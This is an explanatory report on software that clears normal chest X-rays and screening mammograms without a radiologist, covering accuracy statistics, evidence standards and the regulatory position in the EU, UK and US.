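# AI that reads chest X-rays and screening mammograms without a radiologist: proof, supervision and responsibility

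## What it means for software to read a screening image alone

Reading a medical image means interpreting it and recording a result. For chest X-rays and mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), this has been the job of radiologists, who are doctors specialising in imaging, or radiographers with extra training. A few software products now hold European certificates to do part of this work with no human looking at the image first. ChestLink, from the company Oxipit, covers chest X-rays, and a product from the Berlin company Vara covers mammograms. Both report clearly normal examinations without a human reader and send all the others to radiologists, an approach called rule-out or autonomous triage. A cleared examination is one that the software reported as normal and no human read. Autonomous reading is the wider term for any arrangement in which the software's result becomes the report before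 anyone has seen the image.

### How people read the two examinations today

Mammography screening is for healthy women, and England invites them every three years from the age of 50 up to 71. According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026), the programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 women. The year before, services called back 68,664 women for further checks, roughly 3.5% of those screened. Of these, 16,677 turned out to have cancer and about three in four did not (NHS England, 2025).

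Two people must read every screening mammogram in England. *Breast screening*, the programme's guidance for image readers (updated in March 2024), requires each of them to read at least 5,000 cases a year. The second reader can work without knowing the first reader's result, though the paperwork sometimes reveals it. If the two disagree, a third reader or a small consensus panel decides, a step known as arbitration. Some services with high recall rates also arbitrate cases that both readers flagged, which can prevent unnecessary recalls. Cases that both readers passed as normal do not go to arbitration, so it cannot catch a cancer they both missed.

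Most European programmes have two readers examine each mammogram, and the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest two readers over one. The gain is modest. In the evidence table for that advice, two readers find about 6 cancers per 1,000 women and a single reader finds about 5.

*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) puts chest X-rays at around 40% of all diagnostic imaging. Some are screening films of people who feel well and need a tuberculosis check, a visa or a job. Others are of patients with a cough, a fever or chest pain. Usually one person reports the film, with the referring doctor's request in view, and nobody arbitrates. The request matters because a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, to use Nash and colleagues' example, may still need a CT scan after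 a normal film. Software given only the image would treat that smoker the same as a healthy visa applicant with an identical image.

The harm from a missed finding also differs. A missed breast cancer keeps growing until the woman notices a lump or returns for her next screen two or three years later. A missed collapsed lung can harm a patient within hours, but that patient has a doctor at hand who may look at the film and can order another test. A visa applicant whose tuberculosis is missed has no such doctor and may infect other people.

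### A ladder of delegation

Software can take over more or less of this work, and people who argue about "AI in radiology" often have different amounts in mind.

The smallest step is for the software to circle a suspicious spot and leave the radiologist to decide what it is. Companies such as iCAD and Hologic have sold these tools for mammography since the early 2000s. According to Vara, the tools' recurring fault was too many false alarms. The systematic review *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* describes a British study of 6,111 examinations in which one reader with such a tool recalled 6.1% of women, compared with 5.0% for two readers without one.

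The next step is scoring suspicion, in which the software also rates how likely cancer is. In MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden, examinations with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. A human still read every mammogram. Marking and scoring are both in routine use. The vendor Vara claims that more than 60% of Germany's organised breast screening runs on its platform.

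Replacing the second reader goes further, because the software then makes one of the two judgments on many examinations. So far, this has happened mostly in trials and simulations. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of Google's mammography software, simulated the replacement on 115,973 British mammograms and estimated a 32% saving in reading time. The same team also ran the software live at 12 sites in a silent trial, where its results did not affect care. The European Commission's panel suggests AI support for two human readers and suggests against replacing two human readers with one reader and AI, though it rates the certainty of the evidence for both as very low. Its advice against using one reader with AI also conflicts with how MASAI handled low scores.

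ChestLink and Vara have certificates to clear normal examinations without a radiologist. Hughes (2026) writes in *In the Loop, On the Loop, Off the Loop*, an article for a health-technology trade event, that ChestLink clears 40% to 80% of cases at sites that use it. Hughes cites no study for that range, so it warrants the same caution as a vendor's claim. For mammograms, certification is ahead of practice, and Vara itself expects no screening programme to adopt the function "tomorrow".

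At the highest level of autonomy, software reports every examination alone, including abnormal ones. Neither certificate allows this. Tuberculosis screening comes closest, because software may replace the human reader there, but it only produces a score for one disease, which helps decide who needs a further test. It does not report on the rest of the chest.

Evidence for one level of AI autonomy does not carry over to the next. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, the practice recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging, describe a German study of more than a million mammograms in which one AI system, working alone, was less accurate than unaided radiologists. When the system and the radiologists divided the work, they were more accurate than the radiologists alone. So "AI helps radiologists", "AI can safely clear some normal images" and "AI can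 read every image alone" are separate claims, and a study can support one while undermining another.

### Counting errors among 1,000 people

Real screening figures make the usual measures easier to follow. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* followed 99,013 Dutch screening examinations for two years. Scaled down to 1,000 women and rounded, the results look like this:

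| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme recalls the woman | 7 | 29 | 36 |
| Programme does not recall her | 2 | 962 | 964 |
| Total | 9 | 991 | 1,000 |

The recall rate is 36 in 1,000, or 3.6%. Sensitivity is the share of cancers the programme caught, 7 out of 9 (81% before the counts were rounded). Specificity is the share of healthy women it did not recall, 962 out of 991, or 97%. The positive predictive value is the chance that a recalled woman has cancer, 7 out of 36, or about one in five. The negative predictive value is the share of "normal" results that were right, 962 out of 964, or 99.8%.

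The last figure, a negative predictive value of 99.8%, proves little, because software that labelled all 1,000 women normal without analysing any images would score 99.1%. Suppose that a rule-out system clears 600 of these women, including one of the nine with cancer. Its negative predictive value is 599 out of 600, again 99.8%, yet no human has looked at that woman's images. This changes nothing if her cancer was one of the two that the readers missed anyway, but if it was one of the seven they found, the programme now finds six.

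Predictive values also depend on how common abnormalities are among the patients. Suppose software has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 50%. In a screening programme where 1% of people have an abnormality, it would correctly clear 4,950 of every 10,000 films and miss one abnormal film. On a hospital list where half of the films are abnormal, it would correctly clear 2,500 of every 10,000 and miss 50. Its negative predictive value, the share of cleared films that are in fact normal, would fall from 99.98% to 98%.

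For rule-out, specificity is the share of normal films that never reach a radiologist, so it measures the work saved. Developers give up specificity to raise sensitivity. Nash and colleagues report chest X-ray studies that reached sensitivities above 99% with specificities of only 28% to 67%, so between a third and nearly three-quarters of normal films still went to a human. They add that there is no agreed definition of a "normal" chest film, a problem largely absent from mammography. An old scar or a healed rib may count as abnormal in one study and unremarkable in another, which changes the software's score. Loose wording adds to the confusion, as when Hughes credits ChestLink with "99.9% sensitivity for normal chest X-rays", which presumably means the share of abnormal films that it flags.

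The two women in the lower left cell of the table have interval cancers, which are cancers found after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Programmes track the number of interval cancers closely because it is the best count they have of missed cancers, though an imperfect one. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In hindsight, they could see signs of cancer in 31% of the women and none in the other 69%. Many interval cancers, then, were too small, hidden or not yet there for any reader to find on the screening image.

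Sensitivity also depends on the length of follow-up, so a figure means little unless that period is given with it. The British evaluation of Google's software counted cancers over 39 months and found a sensitivity of 44% for the first human reader, compared with 81% for the Dutch programme. The British figure is for one reader and the Dutch figure is for two, and the longer British follow-up includes many cancers that appeared years after the image, so the gap is very unlikely to mean that British readers are half as good.

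### Classifiers, report writers and agents

A fixed image classifier assigns each image a score. Its developer trains it on images with known diagnoses and then freezes it, so that the same image always gets the same score. The software reports the examination as normal if the score is below an operating threshold and sends the image to a radiologist if the score is above it. Every decision belongs in one of the four inner cells of a table like the one above, and anyone who knows the true diagnoses can count the errors.

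A report-writing model produces text, which can be wrong in ways that a score cannot. Hughes mentions one trained on 8 million pairs of chest X-rays and reports. A draft may name the right disease in the wrong lung, describe a tube that is not there, or get the main finding right but leave out a small nodule. A table of true and false positives and negatives cannot capture all of these errors, and somebody has to judge how much each one matters.

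An agentic system does more than read the image. In *Agentic Systems in Radiology*, Bluethgen, Van Veen and colleagues (2025) define an agent as a large language model that runs in a loop with access to external tools and has some freedom to decide which actions to take, when and how. Given a lung nodule, it might fetch last year's scan, call a separate program to measure the growth, look up the follow-up guideline and draft a recommendation, choosing each step based on the one before. They distinguish this from a single request to a language model and from a workflow whose steps a programmer has set in advance. They advise using the simplest design that will do the job, since an agent needs more error handling and oversight. If it fetches the wrong patient's scan at the start, every later step will be wrong too.

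The products certified to read alone are classifiers that decide only whether an examination is clearly normal and hand over everything else. People often use "agentic" for all three kinds of system. Hughes's article about radiology's "next decade of agents" uses ChestLink as its leading example of a system working without a human. When a supplier calls its software agentic, a hospital should ask whether the software can choose its own next step. If it cannot, it is not an agent, and much simpler evidence is enough to judge it.

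### Why programmes want unread examinations

Most screening images are normal. Vara, a vendor, puts the share for mammograms at around 97%, and official English figures support that estimate. About 3.5% of women screened were recalled, and the mammograms of the other 96.5% led to nothing further. Two trained people looked at nearly all of those images.

Such people are scarce. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* reports that the UK is short of 2,313 full-time consultant radiologists, a gap of 32%, which the College forecasts will reach 40% by 2030. More than a million imaging studies in 2024/25 missed the 28-day reporting target. The College campaigns for more training posts, so it has an interest in showing a shortage, but every department in the country answered its survey.

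The same census helps explain why tools that assist radiologists have not met the need. Three-quarters of UK radiology departments now use AI somewhere, but nearly three-quarters of those that use it to help interpret images report no effect on their workload. This is to be expected if a radiologist still has to open and report every image. Large reductions in workload require that some images go unopened. AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, reports a simulation-based estimate that leaving normal mammograms unread could cut the workload by up to 57%. The article is linked to Hologic, which sells mammography equipment, so this too counts as a vendor's figure. The speaker was interested in Germany, where a wider age range for screening will bring in more women.

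However, clearing an image saves less than the average reading time, because clearly normal examinations tend to be quick to read. The College also says the pressure is greatest in CT, MRI and other complex scans, where demand in England grew by 9% in a year while the UK's consultant workforce grew by 4.3%. Clearing chest X-rays would relieve that pressure only indirectly, by freeing staff to report those scans.

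Letting software read images alone would also change the work left to radiologists. Nash and colleagues expect them to face longer runs of difficult cases, become more fatigued, and lose some of their feel for what normal looks like. Trainees would have fewer normal films to learn from. One remedy Nash and colleagues suggest is to put a random selection of normal films back on radiologists' lists, which would use up some of the time the software saved.

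## What regulators allow software to report alone

A hospital or screening programme that wants software to clear examinations alone needs up to three permissions from different bodies. The product must be certified to report images that no radiologist has read. The country's law must not require a human to interpret each image. For screening examinations, the programme's guidelines must also allow software to report alone. The company that makes the software can obtain the certificate itself, but it does not control the law or the guidelines.

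In October 2026 the answers look roughly like this:

| | Is a product certified to report unread? | Does the law require a human to interpret each image? | Do screening guidelines allow unread images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, EU | Yes, ChestLink | Depends on the country | Depends on the purpose of the X-ray |
| Mammogram, EU | Yes, Vara, in organised screening | Depends on the country | Not in some countries |
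| Chest X-ray, UK | Yes, through the European certificate | Probably yes | Depends on the purpose of the X-ray |
| Mammogram, UK | Yes, through the European certificate | Probably yes | No, England requires two human readers |
| Chest X-ray, US | None known | Depends on the state | Depends on the purpose of the X-ray |
| Mammogram, US | None known | Yes, under federal law | Federal law already decides it |

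### What the European certificates cover

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III by the harm they could do. Software that supplies information for a diagnosis starts in Class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health, and to III if the result could be death or irreversible harm. ChestLink and Vara are both in Class IIb, which the trade news site MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk. One could argue that software clearing mammograms belongs in Class III, because a missed breast cancer can kill.

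A manufacturer must hire a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products, to certify a Class IIb device. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines the technical file, including the clinical evidence. The certificate lasts at most five years. During that time, the notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year, and the manufacturer produces an annual safety report.

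The device's class also affects how much of the evidence is public. Makers of Class III devices must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance, but makers of Class IIb software need not. A hospital that wants to know which figures the notified body relied on will probably have to ask the maker for them, and should do so before signing a contract.

Oxipit, then an independent Lithuanian company, obtained ChestLink's certificate in 2022. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* describes the product as reporting chest X-rays without a radiologist when they show no abnormalities. Sectra (2026), the Swedish imaging-software company that has since bought Oxipit, says more narrowly that ChestLink clears only "high-confidence normal" examinations from the radiologist's list. The narrower description is more useful because many normal films will not score as confidently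 normal, and those still go to a radiologist.

According to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, the certificate describes ChestLink as a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device", a phrase that could apply to many products that only help radiologists. A hospital therefore needs to read the intended purpose in the instructions for use, which is the manufacturer's formal statement of what the device is for and which patients it covers. Using ChestLink outside that purpose means using it without certification.

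On 2 September 2026, Vara announced its certificate for clearing mammograms. The certificate covers only organised population screening (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*). It does not cover a woman who has found a lump, even if the same machine takes her mammogram.

According to Vara's press release, every examination that the software does not clear goes to "at least one radiologist". A programme that now uses double reading could therefore start letting the software clear normal examinations and also cut the readers for the rest from two to one. These changes carry separate risks, and evidence that the first is safe would not show that the second is. Vara is certified for ordinary mammograms and for tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast, but the press release does not make clear whether the software may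 report both without a radiologist.

Vara presents PRAIM, its study of 461,818 German women, as an important part of the evidence for the certificate. According to MedTech Dive, it compared ordinary double reading with double reading supported by AI, so radiologists still read the mammograms. Vara largely credits the certification to ATMON, a monitoring system that returns a site to full human reading when its performance signals go outside set limits.

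Neither certificate requires or entitles a hospital to use the product without a radiologist reading the images. The Medical Device Regulation does not affect national law on how health care is organised, including rules about which professionals may use a device. A country can therefore accept ChestLink as a lawful product and still forbid its hospitals from sending out reports that no doctor has checked.

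### Human oversight under the AI Act

Vara claims that ATMON provides the continuous human oversight that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require for "high-risk" systems. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that nearly all diagnostic software is in that group because the Act treats a medical device as high-risk if it contains AI and needs assessment by a notified body. ChestLink and Vara meet both conditions.

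Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, resist the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the setting and how autonomous the system is. A separate article requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

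Vara reads the Act as not requiring a human to look at every image. On this reading, it requires a human "on the loop", who supervises the whole system and can take back control, much as a pilot supervises an autopilot. The text gives this reading some support. Article 14 requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it when a system remotely identifies people by their faces or other bodily features. The legislators could have required a human check of every result for medical images too, but they did not.

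The power to reverse an output is difficult to exercise from a dashboard. A supervisor can see that the software cleared 70% of examinations yesterday instead of the usual 60%, and can switch it off, but has no way of knowing that one of those examinations shows a cancer, so cannot reverse that result. Article 14 requires such powers only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, which leaves room for Vara's interpretation, but no court has ruled on that interpretation for cleared examinations.

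The duty does not yet apply to medical devices either. The original Act would have applied it to them from 2 August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the date to 2 August 2028. The regulation came into force in July 2026, and the new date is unconditional.

The Act applies to a system already on the market before 2 August 2028 only if its design changes significantly after that date. ChestLink and Vara are on sale now, so an unchanged version of either could keep clearing examinations without having to meet Article 14. But developers retrain and update their software, and at some point an update will count as a significant change. A hospital could ask the supplier to commit by contract to meeting Article 14 from August 2028, whether or not the law requires it.

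Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities have a later deadline and must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Many European hospitals and most screening programmes are publicly run, so this deadline will cover their systems if they count as public authorities for this purpose.

The Omnibus could also weaken the human oversight duty in Article 14 before it starts. It allows the European Commission to limit particular requirements of the AI Act, including Article 14, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements it will limit. The Medical Device Regulation has no article devoted to human oversight, so the case for waiving Article 14 on this ground looks weaker than the case for waiving duplicated paperwork.

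The other change, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would go much further. It would revise device law to move medical devices from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, where products are exempt from nearly all the high-risk duties, including Article 14, unless their own sector's law adopts them. The European Parliament had sought the same move in the Omnibus negotiations, according to Taylor Wessing, but the final text moved only machinery. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records support from several governments for the proposed move, and the Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

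The German Medical Association (2026) opposes the move. It wants legislators either to delete it or to copy the high-risk requirements into device law, along with the duties on hospitals that use such systems. The second option would keep the substance of Article 14 in device law. If legislators do neither, Article 14 could stop covering medical devices before August 2028, and the law would never have required the kind of oversight that Vara advertises for them.

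### Why British law probably requires a human signature

In the UK the main obstacle is a set of radiation safety rules, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, or IR(ME)R. Because X-rays carry a small risk of harm, the rules make somebody answerable for each exposure. Nash and colleagues explain that every examination must have an identified referrer, who asks for it, a practitioner, who decides that it is justified, and an operator, who carries out the practical work, including reporting the image. They conclude that a human operator must be the final signatory of the report, which currently makes autonomous reporting illegal in the UK.

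They rely on guidance from the Care Quality Commission, which enforces the regulations in England, and not on a court ruling. Still, their interpretation fits the purpose of the rules. The regulations treat a report as a recorded clinical evaluation of what the image shows and what it implies for the patient. Software given only the image cannot assess those implications, because they depend on the referring doctor's request. A hospital also could not easily satisfy the rules by having a radiologist sign a batch of AI reports without opening the images, because no human would have evaluated them.

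IR(ME)R applies to mammograms as well as chest X-rays, and a European certificate does not override it. Great Britain still accepts medical devices with the European CE mark, so a hospital there may be able to buy ChestLink lawfully. It may use the software for other tasks, such as moving suspicious films to the top of a radiologist's list, but it cannot let the software issue the final report.

As of April 2026, Nash and colleagues knew of no amendment that would lift the requirement. They want professional bodies, regulators, companies and patients to agree on the safety standards that would justify an amendment. They write that Oxipit's software could be used for autonomous reporting in the UK "in the short term", but they also find that the law forbids it. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, is reforming its rules on medical AI, but those rules govern which products companies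 may sell, and changing them would not change the radiation regulations.

Other European countries have rules with the same origin as IR(ME)R, which put an EU directive on radiation protection into British law. The directive requires every medical exposure to take place under a practitioner's clinical responsibility, which includes evaluating the result. Each member state has its own version, and some may interpret the requirement less strictly than Nash and colleagues do, for instance by accepting that a doctor who approves the system and its threshold has taken responsibility for its reports. A hospital in Vilnius or Berlin therefore needs advice on its national radiation law, even if the software is certified.

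### Automated decisions and the patient's right to a human

Data protection law adds a separate condition for decisions that a computer makes alone and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Nash and colleagues describe Article 22 of the UK GDPR as a right to opt out of such decisions, and they count a clinical diagnosis as one. If so, hospitals would have to tell patients in advance, record who objects and offer them a human reader. Many could object. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

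The rule may be stronger than a right to opt out. The UK copied Article 22 from the EU's GDPR, and the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the original as a ban with exceptions, so patients do not have to object first. The main exceptions are the person's explicit consent and a law that authorises the decision, and the conditions are stricter when the decision uses health data. The EU version still applies to hospitals in the EU.

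Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They relax the rules for most automated decisions but keep tight limits on significant decisions that use health data. They also entitle people to be told about such a decision, to challenge it and to have a human intervene. If software had cleared an examination, a radiologist would presumably have to look at the image.

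It is less clear whether reporting an image as normal always counts as a decision made by software alone. When a patient with a cough has a chest X-ray, her doctor receives the "normal" report and decides what to do next. After a normal screening mammogram, a woman gets a letter telling her to come back in two or three years, and nobody considers the result before it takes effect. The case for applying these rules is therefore stronger for mammograms.

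### What the screening guidelines permit

Breast screening guidelines are based on people reading the mammograms. The European Commission's panel advises against using a single reader supported by AI, and letting software clear a mammogram alone departs further from that advice because no person reads the image. The panel's recommendations do not bind national programmes, and the panel could change them because it has low certainty in the evidence.

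The European Society of Breast Imaging takes a similar position for a different reason. Writing for the society in August 2025, Schiaffino and colleagues regard all commercial AI tools for breast imaging as aids to radiologists "at best", because nobody has yet shown that AI improves women's long-term outcomes. They accept that AI could at least partly replace one of two readers, but they want radiologists to be free to overrule it, which a radiologist cannot do without opening the examination. They wrote a year before Vara obtained its certificate, so they did not assess that product's unread mode.

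Vara argues that guidelines had nothing to adopt until now, since no certified product existed. This is partly true, because committees rarely write rules for a product that nobody can buy, and a guideline can omit unread examinations without rejecting them. But Germany, where Vara has most of its business, requires two doctors to read every mammogram in its screening programme, which does exclude unread examinations. Vara accepts that some guidelines do not yet permit the function. It expects the certificate to lead first to research inside screening programmes, where a study protocol and ethical approval could allow a limited departure from the usual rules.

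England's rule that two people read each screening mammogram also prevents software from reading any alone. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers on what screening to offer and how, does not appear to have published any recommendation to allow this. Before an English service could let software clear examinations alone, both the radiation regulations and the screening programme's rule would have to change, and different authorities control them.

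Chest X-rays have no equivalent guidelines in ordinary hospital practice, because most are not part of a screening programme. This removes one of the three hurdles and may help explain why ChestLink's certificate came four years before Vara's. Screening programmes also have a central body that counts interval cancers and can stop a change that is going wrong. Without one, a hospital that lets software clear chest X-rays has to set up that kind of check itself.

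### The United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not appear to have cleared any device to report chest X-rays or mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The evidence is indirect. Vara claims that its product is the first breast AI in the world certified for this purpose, and when Sectra announced its purchase of Oxipit in March 2026, it was still planning to seek the approvals needed to offer Oxipit's products outside Europe. A buyer can check what a product is cleared to do in the "indications for use" that the FDA publishes with each clearance.

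The FDA's device categories also assume a human reader. One covers triage software, which alerts doctors to urgent images. By legal definition, this software does not remove cases from the reading queue, and normal practice remains the default for every case. In American usage, then, "triage" means changing the order in which radiologists read images, whereas Vara's "autonomous triage" means that radiologists never read some images. Another category covers software that detects and characterises disease, and its definition excludes use as a replacement for a clinician's full review.

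A company that wanted its software to clear normal examinations alone would therefore need a new device category. Most radiology software reaches the American market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. No device on sale there issues reports without a radiologist reading the images, so the first would probably have to use the De Novo route, which is for new types of device. In 2018 the FDA used that route to authorise IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist, so the agency has no general objection to software making a diagnosis alone. Some products that draft radiology reports have received the FDA's "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up the review but does not permit a sale.

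In 2020, after the FDA held a workshop on AI in imaging, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) wrote to the agency asking it not to develop a regulatory route for autonomous software yet, explicitly including software that identifies normal examinations (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). They argued that many algorithms had performed poorly on patients unlike those in their training data, and that nobody had a reliable way to check that an algorithm would keep working as scanners and imaging methods changed. They wanted to see existing products used widely under supervision first. As a safer starting point, they proposed software that looks for undiagnosed chronic conditions, such as emphysema or osteoporosis, in images taken for another reason.

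Both organisations represent the people whose work the software would take over, so their arguments need close examination, but they are fairly sound. They worry that the software's performance may change over time, which is the problem Vara built ATMON to address. Their demand for supervised use first is easier to meet now than in 2020, because radiologists in Europe have used AI on hundreds of thousands of screening mammograms while still reading the images themselves.

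American clearances have stayed close to what the letter recommended. In June 2026 DeepHealth (2026), a subsidiary of the imaging company RadNet, announced clearances for two mammography products, both of which leave reading the mammogram to the radiologist. One compares a woman's current mammogram with earlier ones to help the radiologist notice changes. The other flags calcium in the arteries of the breast, which can be an early sign of heart disease and is close to the kind of incidental finding the letter referred to.

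Even with FDA clearance, software could not legally interpret mammograms alone, because the Mammography Quality Standards Act, a federal law from 1992, requires a qualified physician to interpret them. Under the FDA's regulations, this "interpreting physician" needs a medical licence and specific training in mammography, and must read at least 960 examinations every two years. Each report must carry the physician's name. Because the requirement for a physician is in the Act itself, removing it would probably take a vote in Congress.

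No comparable federal law covers chest X-rays, so the FDA's decision on the device and each state's rules on who may practise medicine would matter more. If software starts reporting images without a radiologist in the United States, it will probably start with chest X-rays, as it did in Europe.

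## What a system must show before it reads alone

A hospital cannot learn from a European certificate how many of its own patients the software would wrongly clear. Anyone deciding whether software may read alone therefore needs to know which figures to ask for and how far to trust them.

### Counting missed cancers

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, and 630 of them have a cancer that its readers would detect. The software clears 60,000 women. If its sensitivity is 97%, it sends 611 of the cancers to radiologists and clears the other 19. The negative predictive value is 59,981 out of 60,000, or 99.97%.

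Now suppose the programme chooses the 60,000 women at random and reads none of their mammograms. It would miss about 378 of the 630 cancers, 20 times as many as before, yet the negative predictive value would fall only slightly, to 99.4%.

The same thing happens with real data. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues reviewed 11 chest X-ray studies in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026). By their reconstruction, software in an Indian study of about a million films cleared 99.8% of them and missed a third of the abnormal ones (1,011 of 3,033). Its negative predictive value still works out at 99.9%.

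Results are more informative when they give both the number of missed cancers per 100,000 women and the share of women cleared, because a system that clears very few women will miss very few cancers, however bad it is. For example, a system that cleared only 1,000 women, chosen at random, would miss about six cancers.

Another common figure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that the software gives a random abnormal image a more suspicious score than a random normal one. It averages over every possible operating threshold, but a hospital uses only one. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) tested a commercial product with an AUC of 0.92 on 1,670 Dutch chest X-rays. At a cautious threshold, the product cleared 19% of the X-rays, including four with urgent findings. At the maker's default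 threshold, it cleared 45%, including 28 with urgent findings.

A maker may also offset the cancers its software misses with the extra cancers it helps radiologists find. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation in which software replaced the second reader. The new arrangement found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, and missed 40 that they had found. That is a large net gain, but a programme could get much of it by using the software as an extra reader, with radiologists still reading every mammogram. Cancers missed because the software cleared an examination should therefore be counted separately.

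### How many cancers a safety claim needs

Software that misses 3% of cancers has about a 5% chance of finding all 100 cancers in a test. A perfect score on 100 cancers is therefore weak evidence that the true miss rate is below 3%.

The same calculation shows that, in general, if a system misses none of n cancers, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses is (1 − p)^n, and the upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

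To show that software misses no more than 1% of cancers, a test needs about 300 cancers and no misses. At 6.3 detectable cancers per 1,000 women, that takes roughly 48,000 women. One miss raises the requirement to about 474 cancers, or 75,000 women, and two misses raise it to about 630 cancers, or all 100,000 women in the example. The software in the example missed 19 of 630 cancers, or 3%, but the upper bound on its miss rate is about 4.4%.

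For rarer findings, studies have too few cases to estimate the miss rate precisely. In Schalekamp and colleagues' study, the product cleared none of the 19 films with critical findings, such as a collapsed lung, but a product with a true miss rate of 15% would produce the same result about one time in 20.

The calculation also assumes that the maker fixed the threshold before the test. Someone who chooses it afterwards can always get a perfect score by lowering it until the software clears none of the test cancers.

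### Choosing the reference standard

Every count of misses depends on the reference standard, the diagnosis that the study treats as true. The easiest to obtain is the radiologist's original report, but if the radiologist and the software both miss a tumour, the study counts the software's result as correct. Original reports can omit many abnormalities. In a Danish study of 1,961 chest X-rays, described in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), expert readers judged 1,231 films abnormal, 158 of which were unremarkable according to the original reports.

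Some researchers ask experts to re-read only the films on which the software and the report disagree, so the experts never see films that both got wrong. Schalekamp and colleagues criticise an earlier study for this, because it biases the result in the software's favour.

A panel of experts who read every film is better, but they are still looking at the same kind of image. Schalekamp and colleagues had three chest radiologists classify each film, and the radiologists could see the original report but no CT scans. The panel judged that the software had missed four urgent findings. CT confirmed one of these, a mass beside the left lung root, but had already shown that another, a nodule, was a lymph node. The panel can also err in the other direction, because a film counts as normal if it contains a tumour that no member can see.

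Biopsy settles whether a suspicious area is cancer, but only for women who have been recalled. This is a serious problem when software clears examinations in live use, because nobody recalls the women it clears. Suppose radiologists find all 611 cancers that the software sent them in the example above. The programme's biopsy records would show 611 cancers, all flagged by the software, for an apparent sensitivity of 100%. The 19 women whose cancers the software missed would not appear in the records until they noticed a lump or came back for their next screen.

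Follow-up can find cancers diagnosed after a negative screen, but only if it is long enough. *Interval cancers in the NHS breast cancer screening programme* (Bennett, Sellars and Moss, 2011) reported 0.55, 1.13 and 1.22 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the first, second and third years after a negative screen. A study that stopped after one year would have caught about a fifth of the three-year total.

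Longer follow-up also lowers every reader's measured sensitivity. Google's software had a sensitivity of 91% when the British evaluation counted only cancers found at the original screen, and 54% when it counted all cancers over 39 months. Many later cancers leave no sign on the original mammogram, so the drop is not a concern as long as the study applies the same follow-up to the human readers.

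The choice of standard can determine whether the software or the human reader appears to detect more cancers. In *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the software flagged 86% of the cancers found at screening and the first human reader flagged 91%. Of the interval cancers, the software flagged 32% and the reader 7%. Both comparisons are skewed, because a cancer entered the first group only if human readers found it and the second only if they missed it. With both groups combined, the software and the reader flagged nearly the same number of the 2,011 cancers (1,568 and 1,581).

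Follow-up is also incomplete. The British evaluation excluded women who had neither a later screen nor a recorded cancer, and its researchers accept that this may have removed some underserved women. Local records of interval cancers were incomplete too, so the researchers had to add known cases to match the national figures. Patients who have chest X-rays usually have no next screen, so a study would have to search for later CT scans, hospital admissions and cancer registrations.

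### Defining a normal chest film

"Normal" can mean that a film shows no finding, no new finding, or nothing that needs action. Schalekamp and colleagues sorted their films in enough detail to show how much the choice of definition matters. The table applies three definitions to the same 1,670 films and the same 314 that the software cleared at the cautious threshold.

| What "normal" means | Films that count as normal | Errors among the 314 cleared films |
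|---|---|---|
| No finding at all | 479 (29%) | 60 |
| Nothing clinically relevant | 811 (49%) | 15 |
| Nothing urgent or critical | 1,150 (69%) | 4 |

The software and its threshold are the same in every row. With a looser definition, there are more films the software could correctly clear, and most of its errors count as correct results. Schalekamp and colleagues report negative predictive values of 81%, 94% and 98%, depending on which findings they count, and a manufacturer could truthfully quote any of them.

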